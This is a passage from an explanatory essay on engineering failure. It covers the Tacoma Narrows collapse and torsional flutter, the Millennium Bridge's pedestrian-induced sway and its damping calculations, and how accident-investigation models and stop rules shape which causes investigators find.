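The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables, so wind can lift and twist it if it is light and flexible. This happened repeatedly in the 19th century. Levitsky and Petroski (2009), in *Errors Bridge Centuries*, an exchange of letters between an engineer and a historian of engineering, list three cases, and WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by Washington State's transportation department, adds a fourth:

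- **Menai Strait Suspension Bridge, Wales:** wind extensively damaged the light deck.
- **Brighton Chain Pier, England:** this pier was built like a suspension bridge and suffered similar damage.
- **Wheeling, on the Ohio River, 1854:** a violent windstorm destroyed Charles Ellet's bridge.
- **Niagara-Clifton Bridge, 1889:** its fall was the last major failure of a suspension bridge for five decades.

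John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied the published reports of such damage. He concluded that a deck needed diagonal stay cables and enough weight and stiffness to resist the wind. He published these findings and applied them to a railroad bridge over the Niagara Gorge.

### How designers came to treat wind as a steady push

By the 1930s, designers relied on *deflection theory*, which accounted for the way a heavy deck pulls its cables taut and so helps them keep their shape under traffic. This made deep stiffening trusses seem largely unnecessary. Designers treated wind as a static load, meaning a steady sideways push. According to the bridge historian David Billington, quoted by WSDOT, they showed "almost no recognition that wind created vertical movement at all".

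Clark Eldridge's original design for Tacoma Narrows had trusses 25 feet deep and would have cost $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, a leading authority on deflection theory, replaced them with solid steel girders 8 feet deep and cut the cost to $6.4 million. The main span was 2,800 feet long but only 39 feet wide, a ratio of 72 to 1, compared with 47 to 1 for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its length was 350 times the depth of its girders, compared with 168 times for the Golden Gate. According to *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie* (Cheruku, 2018), it weighed less than a third as much per foot as the Golden Gate.

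The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge began to rise and fall in waves while workers were still building it, and people nicknamed the bridge Galloping Gertie. The waves once reached 48 inches in a wind of only 3 to 4 miles per hour, but on other days the deck stayed still in winds of up to 35 miles per hour. Burt Farquharson, a professor at the University of Washington, studied the motion, and engineers tried to reduce it with tie-downs, stays and hydraulic dampers, without much success. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, which also had shallow girders instead of trusses, had begun to oscillate soon after it was finished. Petroski counts it among several bridges of the late 1930s that had trouble with wind.

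On November 7, 1940, four months after the bridge opened, the wind at Tacoma reached about 42 miles per hour. The deck moved up and down 36 to 38 times a minute until about 10 a.m., when a clamp holding the deck's center ties to the north cable slipped. The deck then began to twist about 14 times a minute, tilting the roadway by as much as 45 degrees. Three people crawled to safety, and most of the main span fell shortly after 11 a.m.

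### What the 1941 board concluded

The federal government appointed a board of three engineers, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, who reported their findings in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* in March 1941. Frank Griggs, who restores historic bridges, reprinted their 15 conclusions in STRUCTURE magazine in 2022.

The board found that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could safely resist "all static forces, including wind, usually considered" in such designs. Materials and workmanship were good. The bridge failed because wind made it oscillate, and it was extraordinarily flexible and could absorb little of that motion. The board added that a bridge stiff enough for static forces may not be stiff enough for dynamic ones, which change as the structure moves. Checking Moisseiff's calculations more carefully would not have saved the bridge, because they did not cover dynamic forces. At the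 Hyatt Regency, by contrast, a routine calculation would have exposed the fault.

The board acknowledged that aerodynamic forces had "proven disastrous in the past" to lighter and shorter suspension bridges, but said nobody had realized they could affect one as large as this. It also concluded that engineers already knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span, and that further research would mainly make such bridges cheaper. The knowledge needed to prevent the collapse therefore existed, even though nobody could explain the collapse in detail.

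The federal agencies that funded the bridge had relied on the reputation of its consultants, and the board considered them "entirely justified" in doing so. That seems generous, because reputation is a poor safeguard when the leading designers all share an assumption. Ammann, a member of the board, was one of those designers and had worked extensively with Moisseiff.

### Why the collapse was not simple resonance

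The wind at Tacoma had no steady rhythm that matched the bridge's twisting, so resonance, though a popular explanation, does not account for the collapse. Resonance occurs when an outside force pushes a structure in time with one of its natural rhythms, as when someone pushes a child on a swing.

Swirls of air called vortices break away from a blunt object at regular intervals. Their frequency is roughly *SU*/*D*, where *U* is the wind speed, *D* is the depth of the object and *S* is a number that depends on its shape. With Cheruku's value of 0.11 for *S*, girders 8 feet deep in a wind of 42 miles per hour (61.6 feet per second) would shed vortices about 0.85 times a second, which Cheruku rounds to 1. The deck was twisting only about 0.23 times a second.

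Most engineers now attribute the final motion to *torsional flutter*, in which the deck's own movement controls the force that drives it:

1. The deck tilts slightly, which changes the angle at which it meets the wind.
2. The air then exerts a twisting force that varies as the deck moves.
3. Above a certain wind speed, that force pushes the deck in the direction it is already turning, so each twist takes energy from the wind.
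4. If the deck gains more energy than its damping removes, the twists grow until something breaks.

*Damping* is anything that removes energy from a vibration, such as friction in the joints. Engineers use the term *negative damping* for a force that adds energy to the motion and grows in proportion to its speed. Wind can produce negative damping without gusting in a regular rhythm.

Some details remain disputed. WSDOT says vortices helped start the twisting, while Cheruku regards them as a result of the motion. Researchers also disagree about whether the slipping clamp caused the change from vertical waves to twisting.

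### Had engineers forgotten, or was the problem new?

Four months after the collapse, Columbia University professor J. K. Finch reviewed a century of wind failures for *Engineering News-Record*. Finch argued that the bridge's movements seemed new to modern engineers but "had simply been forgotten". Petroski agrees, and calls the gradual removal of stay cables and then stiffening trusses a "devolutionary trend".

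Ammann saw the collapse differently. In a passage that STRUCTURE magazine quotes, he wrote that a structure of unprecedented size brings problems for which "neither theory nor practical experience furnish an adequate guide". He argued that engineers must then rely on judgment and accept that progress will involve occasional failures.

Ammann was right about the theory. Theodore Theodorsen had published an analysis of flutter in aircraft wings in 1934, but according to Cheruku, engineers made little attempt to extend such work to bridges until Robert Scanlan did so in 1971. In 1940 no bridge designer could have calculated the wind speed at which the deck would start to twist. Bridge engineers did not yet understand the mechanism, although aeronautical engineers already understood a related process.

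He was less convincing about experience. Tacoma Narrows stood out for its flexibility rather than its size. The Golden Gate Bridge had a much longer main span, but the board itself said Tacoma Narrows' flexibility was "greatly in excess" of any other long-span suspension bridge. Wind had wrecked similarly flexible, light bridges in the 19th century, and Roebling's advice would have pointed toward a heavier, stiffer deck. Engineers who have studied Eldridge's design believe it would have survived.

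According to WSDOT, the best designers of the 1930s blamed the earlier failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. This suggests that they knew some of those bridges had fallen but had the wrong explanation, so "forgotten" is not quite accurate either. Reminding them of those failures would not have helped much unless somebody had also persuaded them that wind was responsible. Petroski makes a similar point when he says that later engineers did not see the old lesson as relevant to modern structures.

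The choice of such a light, shallow deck is therefore best described as unabsorbed knowledge, and the inability to calculate flutter as a mechanism gap. There is also some evidence of a failure to act on warnings, because the bridge had been moving visibly for months. But engineers were studying the motion and trying to stop it, and Griggs says that nobody believed the bridge was unsafe. The replacement opened in 1950, two decades before Scanlan's work on flutter in bridges, with trusses 33 feet deep and open grates in the roadway to let wind through.

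### The Millennium Bridge and the reports already in print

The London Millennium Bridge, a footbridge across the Thames, opened on June 10, 2000. Some engineers count it as another case in a proposed thirty-year cycle of bridge failures. The engineering firm Arup designed it with the architects Foster and Partners and the sculptor Anthony Caro. To keep it slender, they let the cables dip only 2.3 meters over a central span of 144 meters.

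Up to 2,000 people were on the bridge at once. Video later showed the south span swaying about 50 mm from its resting position at 0.8 cycles a second, and the center span about 75 mm at 1 cycle a second. People stopped walking or held on to the handrails. The sway died down whenever the crowd thinned or stood still. The bridge closed on June 12.

Arup had allowed for some sideways force from pedestrians, but not nearly enough. Walkers take about two steps a second. Each step pushes mainly downward but also slightly to one side, alternating left and right, so the sideways push repeats about once a second. Engineers had assumed that these small pushes would largely cancel out in a crowd.

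Several people had already reported otherwise:

- **1972:** A German report described strong sideways vibration when 300 to 400 people crossed a new steel footbridge at its opening. Its natural sideways frequency was about 1.1 Hz.
- **1975:** Someone filmed the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large road bridge in New Zealand, swaying at about 0.7 Hz under a crowd of demonstrators.
- **1987:** Hugo Bachmann and Walter Ammann included the German case in a book on vibrations caused by people and machines.
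- **1993:** Yozo Fujino and colleagues published a study of a crowded Japanese footbridge that swayed at 0.9 Hz. They followed people's heads on video and estimated that 20% of the crowd was walking in step.

That June, Arup director Tony Fitzpatrick said that only a couple of similar cases were on record. He added that the embarrassed owner of a Japanese footbridge had forbidden engineers to publicize what they learned from its swaying in 1989, according to Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000). If this was the bridge in Fujino's study, the ban had not lasted, because the study had been published seven years earlier.

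Arup had an obvious interest in presenting the effect as obscure, but bridge codes did not cover it, and David Newland, a Cambridge engineer and independent adviser to the bridge's main funder, also said it was not well known at the time. The early reports were of limited use to a designer because, according to Fitzpatrick and a colleague, Roger Ridsdill Smith, in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, none of them included measurements of the force that walkers exert on a moving deck. A designer who had read Fujino's paper would have known that a crowd could make such a bridge sway, and could have ordered tests or left room for dampers, but could not have calculated how many people it would take.

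### How many walkers are too many?

To measure that force, Arup ran laboratory tests on moving platforms, then asked 100 people to walk on the bridge itself in July 2000, and later used crowds of up to 275. Sensors recorded the deck's acceleration. Because the engineers had measured the bridge's damping separately, they could calculate from its motion how much energy the walkers were adding. Newland's *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* describes the method.

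The average sideways force from each walker turned out to be roughly proportional to the sideways speed of the deck:

*F* = *kv*

The force acts in the direction in which the deck is already moving, so walkers provide negative damping, as the wind did at Tacoma. Each additional walker cancels a little more of the bridge's own damping. At a critical number, *N*, none is left, and any slight sway will grow. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, reported Arup's research. Živanović, Pavic and Reynolds (2005), in *Vibration serviceability of footbridges under human-induced excitation*, give the resulting formula:

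*N* = 8π*cfM* / *k*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the north span |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Damping, as a fraction of the amount that would just prevent the span from swinging back and forth | 0.0075 |
| *f* | Natural frequency of the sideways sway | 1.03 Hz |
| *M* | Modal mass, the effective mass of the span in that sway | 113,000 kg |
| *k* | Sideways force per walker for each meter per second of deck speed | 300 newton-seconds per meter |

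The formula comes from balancing the energy that walkers add against the energy that damping removes. Damping resists the span's movement with a force of 4π*cfM* per unit of speed. A walker at midspan adds a force of *k* per unit of speed, but one near the end has little effect because the deck hardly moves there. Walkers spread evenly along the span have, on average, half the effect of a walker at midspan. Setting *Nk*/2 equal to 4π*cfM* gives the formula.

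For the north span:

*N* = 8π × 0.0075 × 1.03 × 113,000 / 300 ≈ 73 walkers

In Arup's test on that span, however, the deck moved only slightly until 166 people were walking. The sway then grew so violently that the engineers stopped the test. The formula therefore predicted trouble with less than half that number of people.

Part of the difference may come from how the test worked. *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation* (Low and Burnton, 2004) reports that sway did not always begin as soon as a crowd passed the critical number, as if something had to trigger it. The engineers were also adding people in steps, and slow growth near the threshold is easy to miss. The inputs are uncertain too. The damping and mass in the table come from *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005). With damping of 0.017 instead of 0.0075, the formula would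 give a critical number of 166. The value of *k* is an average from tests between about 0.5 and 1 Hz, and may not be right for every span. The formula can show that a bridge needs more damping, but it is less suited to predicting exactly how large a crowd will move it. Newland estimates that the north span could hold about 700 people, far above either number.

### Curing the sway

Arup could have stiffened the bridge so that its natural frequencies were too high for walkers to excite. The center span's lowest sideways frequency was 0.49 Hz, and Arup wanted to raise it above 1.3 Hz. Frequency rises only with the square root of stiffness, so this would have required roughly nine times the stiffness, and more to offset the weight of the added steel. Arup chose to add damping instead.

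The same formula shows how much the center span needed. The bridge weighs about 2 tonnes per meter, so the span weighs 288 tonnes, and about half of that counts as modal mass in its simplest sway. Arup designed for two people per square meter, or about 1,150 on a deck 4 meters wide. Rearranging the formula gives:

*c* = *Nk* / (8π*fM*) = 1,150 × 300 / (8π × 0.49 × 144,000) ≈ 0.19

This is close to Arup's own figure of just over 20%, compared with 1% or less in the original bridge.

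Arup installed 37 viscous dampers, which work like the shock absorbers in a car, and more than 50 tuned masses, which are weights on springs that absorb vibration. On January 30, 2002, a crowd of 2,000 people walked across at three different speeds. Newland reports that the bridge's acceleration was typically less than a sixth of the agreed limit. The bridge reopened the next month.

### Falling into step or keeping one's balance

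Arup called the effect *synchronous lateral excitation*. In its account, a few people happen to step together and move the deck slightly. Others find it more comfortable to walk in time with the movement, so their pushes add up and the deck moves further.

In 2005, Strogatz and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model by adapting equations that describe how fireflies come to flash together. In the model, each walker has a natural pace, which the swaying deck shifts toward the bridge's rhythm. With a small crowd, the steps stay random and the bridge stays still. Above a critical number of walkers, the bridge starts to sway as people fall into step, and each effect reinforces the other.

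The model reproduced the north-span test well, but the researchers had chosen one of its main parameters, a walker's sensitivity to the sway, to match the crowd size at which the bridge became unstable in that test. Its match with that crowd size is therefore weak evidence for the model. The predicted sway of about 20 mm is better evidence because they did not adjust the model again to obtain it. They described their equation for how people change their pace as hypothetical and proposed experiments to test it.

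The idea had some direct support from laboratory tests, cited by Živanović and colleagues, in which a person had about a 40% chance of adapting to a platform that moved 5 mm at 1 Hz. Evidence from real bridges was harder to reconcile with it. The Millennium Bridge's center span also swayed at about 0.5 Hz, half the usual sideways rhythm of walking. Feldman (2010), in *London bridge's wobble and sway*, points out that ordinary walking in step would not drive such a slow sway. This objection is not conclusive, because people in a crowd may walk more slowly, and Low and Burnton describe walkers weaving from side to side with the deck at 0.48 Hz. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, however, sensors recorded a crowd exciting two sways at once, and neither matched the average walking pace.

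The physicist Brian Josephson had suggested another explanation four days after the bridge opened. He compared the crowd to people standing up in a small boat, whose efforts to keep their balance make it rock more. The engineer Chris Barker later argued that a crowd could increase the sway without anyone walking in step. In 2009 John Macdonald, an engineer at Bristol, developed this idea in *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians*, using a model from research on human balance. People on a swaying deck keep their balance mainly by changing where they put their feet rather than when. Macdonald found that this adjustment alone could feed energy into the bridge.

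*Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) explains why the sideways pushes of people walking out of step need not cancel. Two people may put a foot down at the same moment, one pushing the deck to the left and the other equally hard to the right. If the deck moves left during the step, it carries their feet with it while their bodies lag behind. The leg pushing left then leans further and pushes harder, while the leg pushing right becomes more upright and pushes sideways less. The net push is to the left, the direction the deck is already moving.

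Belykh and colleagues then simulated crowds using three models of walking. In one, people could not change the timing of their steps, and in another they tended strongly to fall into step with the bridge. In all three, the bridge became unstable when the walkers' negative damping exceeded its own damping. Where people fell into step, they did so after the sway had begun to grow. The researchers also reviewed reports from nearly 30 bridges and found little evidence that people had walked in step. Allan McRobie, one of the researchers, had also co-written the 2005 paper.

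The balance explanation fits more of the evidence, especially the slow sways and the Clifton measurements, but it depends on how people place their feet. In the simplest of the three models, walkers add energy to the bridge if they respond to their speed relative to the ground, but can remove energy if they respond to their speed relative to the deck. Laboratory experiments give some support to the idea that walkers respond to their speed relative to the ground, though Belykh and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is limited. Falling into step may still make a sway worse once it has begun.

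The University of Bristol's press release *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained* says that the engineers who fixed the bridge "were right all along". They were right that walkers acted as negative dampers, but Arup had also mistakenly said that people did this by falling into step. The mistake did not spoil the repair, because the formula needs only the average force per walker, which Arup had measured. The formula is the same whether that force comes from people's timing or their balance.

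The explanation matters more for untested bridges. If people had to walk in step to cause trouble, a designer might conclude that a bridge with a sideways frequency of 0.4 Hz was safe, since few people walk that slowly. Belykh and colleagues warn that this conclusion would be dangerous. *Structural lateral dynamic stability requirements due to pedestrian loading* (Czaplewski and Bocian, 2025) says researchers now know that walking in step is neither the main cause of such sway nor necessary for it. Yet the guidance proposed for the next European design codes still assumes that pedestrians walk in step. Bocian also worked on the 2021 study, so the paper does not settle the dispute independently, but it suggests that newer research on the sway has yet to reach the codes.

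## Accident models and the point at which investigators stop asking why

The board that investigated Tacoma Narrows traced the collapse to an extremely flexible deck and excused the federal agencies that had relied on the designers' reputation. Its members could have gone on to ask why the agencies had no independent reviewer, why the cheaper design had been chosen, or how one theory came to dominate bridge engineering, and each answer would have raised another question.

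Investigators can in theory keep asking why forever, as Cedergren and Petersen (2011) point out in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, so an accident has no fixed number of causes. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, gives the trivial example that an injured worker would have escaped injury by staying away from work that day. Investigators therefore need a *stop rule*, an explicit or tacit criterion for when to stop looking for further causes. They will miss any organizational failure behind a broken part if they stop there, and will probably find something wrong with the organization if they keep going.

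### Three reasons to stop

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that the causes people identify after an accident depend on a pragmatic stop rule. Cedergren and Petersen list the three situations in which he said investigators typically stop.

Investigators sometimes stop because the evidence runs out. At the Hyatt Regency, they could not obtain the original design calculations, and after the Aloha accident they could not establish whether staff had skipped an inspection or done it badly. How soon the evidence runs out also depends on how many people are looking for it. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* (Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 108 Swedish investigators and found that they considered their staffing rather scarce.

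Investigators also stop when they reach a familiar kind of fault that seems to explain the accident. Leveson and Turner complain that most earlier accounts of the Therac-25 blamed a software error "and stopped there". Investigators who accept a familiar explanation can miss a gap in knowledge of the failure mechanism as easily as an organizational failure, because an unknown process may leave damage that looks like the result of a known one.

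The third point at which investigators stop is a cause they know how to fix. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL redesigned the Therac-25's switch system without having reproduced the fault. Its engineers knew how to improve a switch, but the redesign did not show that a switch failure had caused the patient's injury.

All three rules depend on the investigators' records, experience and available remedies as well as on the accident itself. Two competent teams can therefore identify different causes of the same accident without either making a factual mistake.

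### How a model directs the search

Investigators also work from an *accident model*, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. The table applies five well-known models to the earlier example of a seafront walkway that falls when a corroded bolt snaps.

| Model | What an investigator would ask about the walkway | Where the search tends to end |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich's dominoes | Who did something unsafe, or which part was dangerous, just before the fall? | The fitter or the bolt |
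| Reason's layers of defence | Why did the code, the design check and the inspections all fail to catch the problem? | Earlier decisions by managers |
| HFACS | Which standard categories of human and organizational failure apply? | The firm's policies and resources |
| Rasmussen's levels | How did decisions by the crew, the firm, the regulator and the government affect one another? | Government |
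| STAMP | Who had to keep the walkway safe, and what did they believe about the bolts? | The edge of the control system the investigator has drawn |

H. W. Heinrich's book on industrial accidents, first published in 1931, described an injury as the last in a row of five dominoes, after ancestry and social environment, personal fault, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, and the accident itself. Heinrich wrote that the fall of the first domino would topple the rest, but admitted that the chain often breaks, because people with faults may act safely and unsafe acts may hurt nobody. Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, calls this a "massive contradiction" but adds that the domino comparison hardly affected Heinrich's practical advice. Heinrich told safety engineers to concentrate on the unsafe act or hazard and its immediate reasons, which keeps the investigation close to the injury.

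The British psychologist James Reason drew attention to earlier causes. He distinguished *active failures*, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, from *latent conditions*, which can go unnoticed for years. A designer's decision or a cut in the maintenance budget can create a latent condition. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the first diagram of Reason's model to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee later suggested showing the planes as slices of Swiss cheese, and Reason published that simplified version for doctors in 2000.

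In the Swiss cheese model, each slice is a defence, and an accident happens when the holes in the slices line up. If three independent defences each fail one time in 100, all three will fail together one time in a million. According to Hopkins, major accidents happen because planned defences were missing, not because of extraordinarily bad luck. Investigators using the model therefore ask why each defence was missing, and they may find no active failure by the people operating the machine. Hopkins gives Challenger as an example, because nothing the crew did contributed to its loss.

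Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned Reason's scheme into a checklist, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), originally for military aviation. It has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them more likely, supervision, and the influence of the organization. Its standard categories let analysts compare and count causes across many accidents. But the original version stops at the organization, so it has no obvious place for a regulator's mistake or for a well-founded belief, shared by an entire profession, that turns out to be false.

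Rasmussen's model extends from the hazardous process and the staff who run it, through management and the company, to regulators and government. People at each level make decisions that limit what people at the other levels can do. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) retells his example of the car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people decided on the design of the ship and the harbor, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the running of the vessel. Each decision could look correct to the person making it, and nobody saw how the decisions might combine.

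Nancy Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an agency, acts on a process, receives feedback and relies on some picture of the process's current state. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, which is possible even if no part breaks.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows how. According to Leveson and colleagues, the lander's legs produced stray signals when they unfolded, and the software interpreted these as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and software both worked as specified, and the stray signals were expected, but the designers had not considered how the legs and software would interact. No new physics was involved, so by the definitions used earlier this was an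 organizational failure, even though an investigator looking for a broken part would have found none.

CAST, Leveson's method for applying STAMP to a past accident, starts with the hazard and the limits that should have contained it. Investigators then draw a diagram of everyone and everything responsible for enforcing those limits. For each controller, they ask what it did, what information it had and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. They also look for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication or changes over the years. These steps make it harder to stop at an operator's mistake, but investigators still need a rule for deciding whether the diagram ends with the company, the regulator or the legislature.

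### Do investigators find what they look for?

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, compared eight investigation manuals by their assumptions about how accidents happen, the kinds of factors they covered, and the steps they prescribed. All eight used what the paper calls *complex linear* models, in which several lines of cause and effect combine, as when an unsafe act coincides with a weakened defence. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organization and information.

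The researchers concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions of their model and typically become the list of things to fix. This is plausible, but manuals only set out what investigators are told to look for, so a study of them cannot show whether investigators follow those instructions or whether a different manual would lead them to different causes.

Cedergren and Petersen came closer to testing this by analyzing what investigators wrote. They studied all 35 reports on railway accidents that three Scandinavian investigation boards issued in 2008 and 2009, leaving out trams, subways and thematic reports. They identified all 1,576 statements of a cause and sorted them into three groups based on Rasmussen's levels.

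| Level of the cause | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, physical processes and staff | 72% | 68% | 78% |
| Company and management | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Regulators, associations and government | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| Formal investigation method | Yes | Yes | No |

Two boards consistently used formal methods and the third used none, yet the proportions were similar. The researchers suggest that the investigators' backgrounds mattered more than the methods. No board had more than four dedicated railway investigators, and most of them had technical or operational experience, for example as train drivers. That explanation is reasonable, but the study had no board staffed mainly by psychologists or former managers for comparison.

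The imbalance is also smaller than it looks, because the first row combines equipment with staff. MTO ("man, technology, organization"), one of the methods in use, gives equal weight to human, organizational and technical factors, according to the foreword to *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008). Equal weight would put about two-thirds of the causes in the first row, close to the share at boards A and B. The near-absence of regulators and governments is more striking. But the number of statements about a cause does not measure its importance, since a report may need 20 sentences to describe a broken wheel and only one to record that nobody had paid for inspections.

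For a follow-up study, *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 Swedish investigators about how they moved from causes to recommendations. Six worked in health care, four on road accidents, and three each in rail, shipping, nuclear power and the national workplace-safety authority. Many stopped at "preventable causes", the level at which they could find a remedy that was practical at the time, as in Rasmussen's third stop rule. Earlier research had identified cognitive and political biases that separate remedies from causes, but most of the obstacles the investigators described were more like the factors that produce organizational accidents.

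*Olycksutredning och sedan?* (roughly, "Accident investigation, and then?"), a later report on the project by Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012), says that investigators chose remedies partly according to which causes mattered most and partly according to how easily they could think of a concrete proposal. Organizations resisted recommendations because they objected to the cost, did not want to follow the rules, wanted better justification or did not consider safety very important. A balanced analysis could therefore lead to a lopsided set of changes. These findings rely on what investigators said about their own work, but they have little reason to invent such shortcomings.

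### Three answers for the Hyatt Regency

The Hyatt Regency collapse shows how an investigating body's task can determine where it stops asking why. Three bodies dealt with the same walkways and two-rod connection.

| Body | Its job | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| National Bureau of Standards | To find the most probable physical cause | The connection was too weak for its load |
| Missouri's licensing board | To decide whether the engineers should keep their licenses | The engineers failed in their duty to check a design they had sealed |
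| American Society of Civil Engineers | To guide how the profession works | Engineers and fabricators had no clear division of responsibility |

The bureau could test copies of the connection but had no authority to judge anyone's conduct, and its job was done once it knew the strength and the load. The licensing board started from that result and asked who should have made the calculation. It could discipline engineers but not the steel fabricator or the hotel's owner, so the furthest cause it could act on was a breach of an engineer's duty. The society could do little about a single engineer's negligence, but it could influence how thousands of firms divided their work, and a confusing custom could cause trouble on the next project too.

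The three bodies took very different views of engineers' custom of leaving such connections to the fabricator. In the licensing case, the court rejected the custom as a defense for Jack Gillum. The profession saw the custom itself as the problem, because it allowed each firm to assume that the other had designed the connection. Both conclusions are consistent with the same facts.

None of the three made the rushed schedule or the owner's refusal to pay for an on-site representative its main finding. That fits their remits, but it is easy to match a finding to a remit in hindsight. A death in a Swedish hospital in 2010 is a harder test of whether remits explain where investigators stop, because three bodies with different duties investigated it and stopped at much the same point.

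The patient was recovering from heart-valve surgery. When the surgical intensive care unit ran short of beds, doctors moved her to the cardiology unit, where a nurse found her lifeless that night. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017), in *One event, three investigations*, compared the resulting reports:

- The hospital wanted to know what had caused the death and how to prevent another. Its report took four months and ran to 14 pages.
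- The National Board of Health and Welfare had to decide whether the hospital had met its legal obligations. It took 24 months and produced 18 pages, mostly reviewing the hospital's own account.
- The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority had no client and could address its recommendations only to regulators. It took 33 months and produced 81 pages.

The hospital and the Accident Investigation Authority each listed four causes, all within the hospital and all from the roughly six hours between the transfer and the death. Both reports mentioned a poor handover, the arrangements for patients placed in another unit, and the staff's use of the heart monitor. The authority had found 17 incident reports about cardiac monitoring in that unit between 2006 and 2012, and a 366-page Swedish instruction manual. It still concentrated on procedures and their management instead of asking whether people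 could reasonably use the equipment.

Wrigstad and colleagues conclude that the investigators all assumed the system was safe as long as staff followed the rules. However, the three reports were not independent, because the later ones used the hospital's account as a main source. The bodies' remits also had some effect on their recommendations. The hospital proposed changes to procedures and staff behavior, while the authority told the regulator to make sure the hospital had a working safety management system. A remit can therefore limit what investigators recommend without determining which causes they identify.

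### Is there an organizational cause behind every accident?

If investigators can always find an organizational cause by digging further, then finding one is weak evidence that the accident was an organizational failure. Some leading researchers come close to accepting that investigators always can. Leveson and colleagues write that organizational factors play a role in almost all accidents. Larouzee and Le Coze report that Reason expected almost any investigation to reveal latent conditions, and more of them the deeper it went. Hopkins says that asking why defences were missing "leads inevitably to organisational causes".

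Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators find some organizational weakness behind 95% of accidents caused by organizational failure and 90% of those caused by a mechanism gap. Finding a weakness then multiplies the odds of organizational failure by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The Aloha accident shows why the second percentage could be high. Boeing's fatigue test left out salt, age and bad adhesive, and an investigator could call that an inadequate testing program. But Boeing's engineers left them out because of a belief about fatigue that was reasonable at the time.

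Much of the criticism of the Swiss cheese model concerns other matters. Leveson called it a reinvention of Heinrich's dominoes. Hopkins replies that a falling domino is enough to knock over the next one, whereas a failed defence normally leaves the next one standing. Each failure in Reason's model is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient alone. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, associated the model with a Newtonian view that every effect has an equally large cause, whereas disasters can grow out of small, ordinary events. Hopkins answers that Newton's law of action and reaction is about forces and does not imply this about accidents. Hopkins's argument is stronger in both cases, since a very small hole can complete the path through Reason's defences.

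In the podcast episode *Is Swiss cheese helpful for understanding accident causation?*, Provan and Rae complain that the Swiss cheese model offers too little guidance. Because the diagram does not specify what counts as a hole, it is easy to find one. Safeguard's *Pure reason*, an essay on Reason's work, says that the model is static and explains little about how defences wear away. Reason once drew a mouse nibbling at the cheese to represent this erosion, but the drawing does not explain why managers would cut an inspection budget or why nobody would object.

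Reason came to share some of these doubts. In 1997 he wrote that the search for causes remote from the accident in time and place might have gone too far. He later argued that such conditions are also present in organizations that have no accidents, so they cannot explain why one organization had an accident and another did not. He also defended himself by saying that he never intended to produce a scientific model, which Provan and Rae call the worst excuse an academic could give.

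Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model partly because high-risk industries still use it, which shows that people find it convenient but not that it is accurate. Reason's original purpose gives them a better argument. He wanted managers to look for latent conditions before an accident, much as a doctor checks blood pressure before a heart attack. A weakness can be worth repairing even if it is common and rarely leads to disaster. Hopkins similarly recommends concentrating on causes that somebody can control. That is sensible advice for prevention, but it is also Rasmussen's third stop rule, and it does not show whether a particular accident happened because people lacked knowledge or failed to use it.

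The objection also applies less to routine investigations than to famous disasters. In the Scandinavian railway reports, only about a quarter of the stated causes concerned companies and management, and the investigators of the Swedish hospital death stopped asking why well before they reached the health system's shortage of beds. Investigators evidently do not pursue organizational causes as far as they could, so a report that names none is poor evidence that none existed.

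A specific organizational finding proves more than a vague one. "Poor safety culture" could describe almost any firm after an accident. At the Hyatt Regency, G.C.E.'s own procedures called for a detailed check of that kind of connection, and Daniel Duncan did not make it. To use invented figures again, if investigators found such a skipped check behind half of all organizational failures but only 5% of mechanism gaps, finding one would multiply the odds that an accident was an organizational failure by ten.

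## Tests for telling missing knowledge from a failure to use it

A skipped check, like the one at the Hyatt Regency, is only one kind of evidence that an accident was an organizational failure. Investigators can look for more by asking five questions:

1. Could someone have calculated the failure from theory published before the accident?
2. Did the inquiry need new experiments on the phenomenon, or only on the particular part?
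3. Do documents from before the accident contain specific warnings?
4. Would a competent peer following normal practice have caught the problem?
5. Did the remedy change formulas and test methods, or duties and procedures?

These questions combine investigators' practice with ideas from the literature on failures, and are not an official standard. An older scheme, in Blockley's *Analysis of Structural Failures* (1977), scored major accidents on a set of statements and ranked them by "inevitability" to help predict future failures. But whoever scored them knew that all the structures had failed, so a high score is hard to interpret.

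### Calculation from published theory

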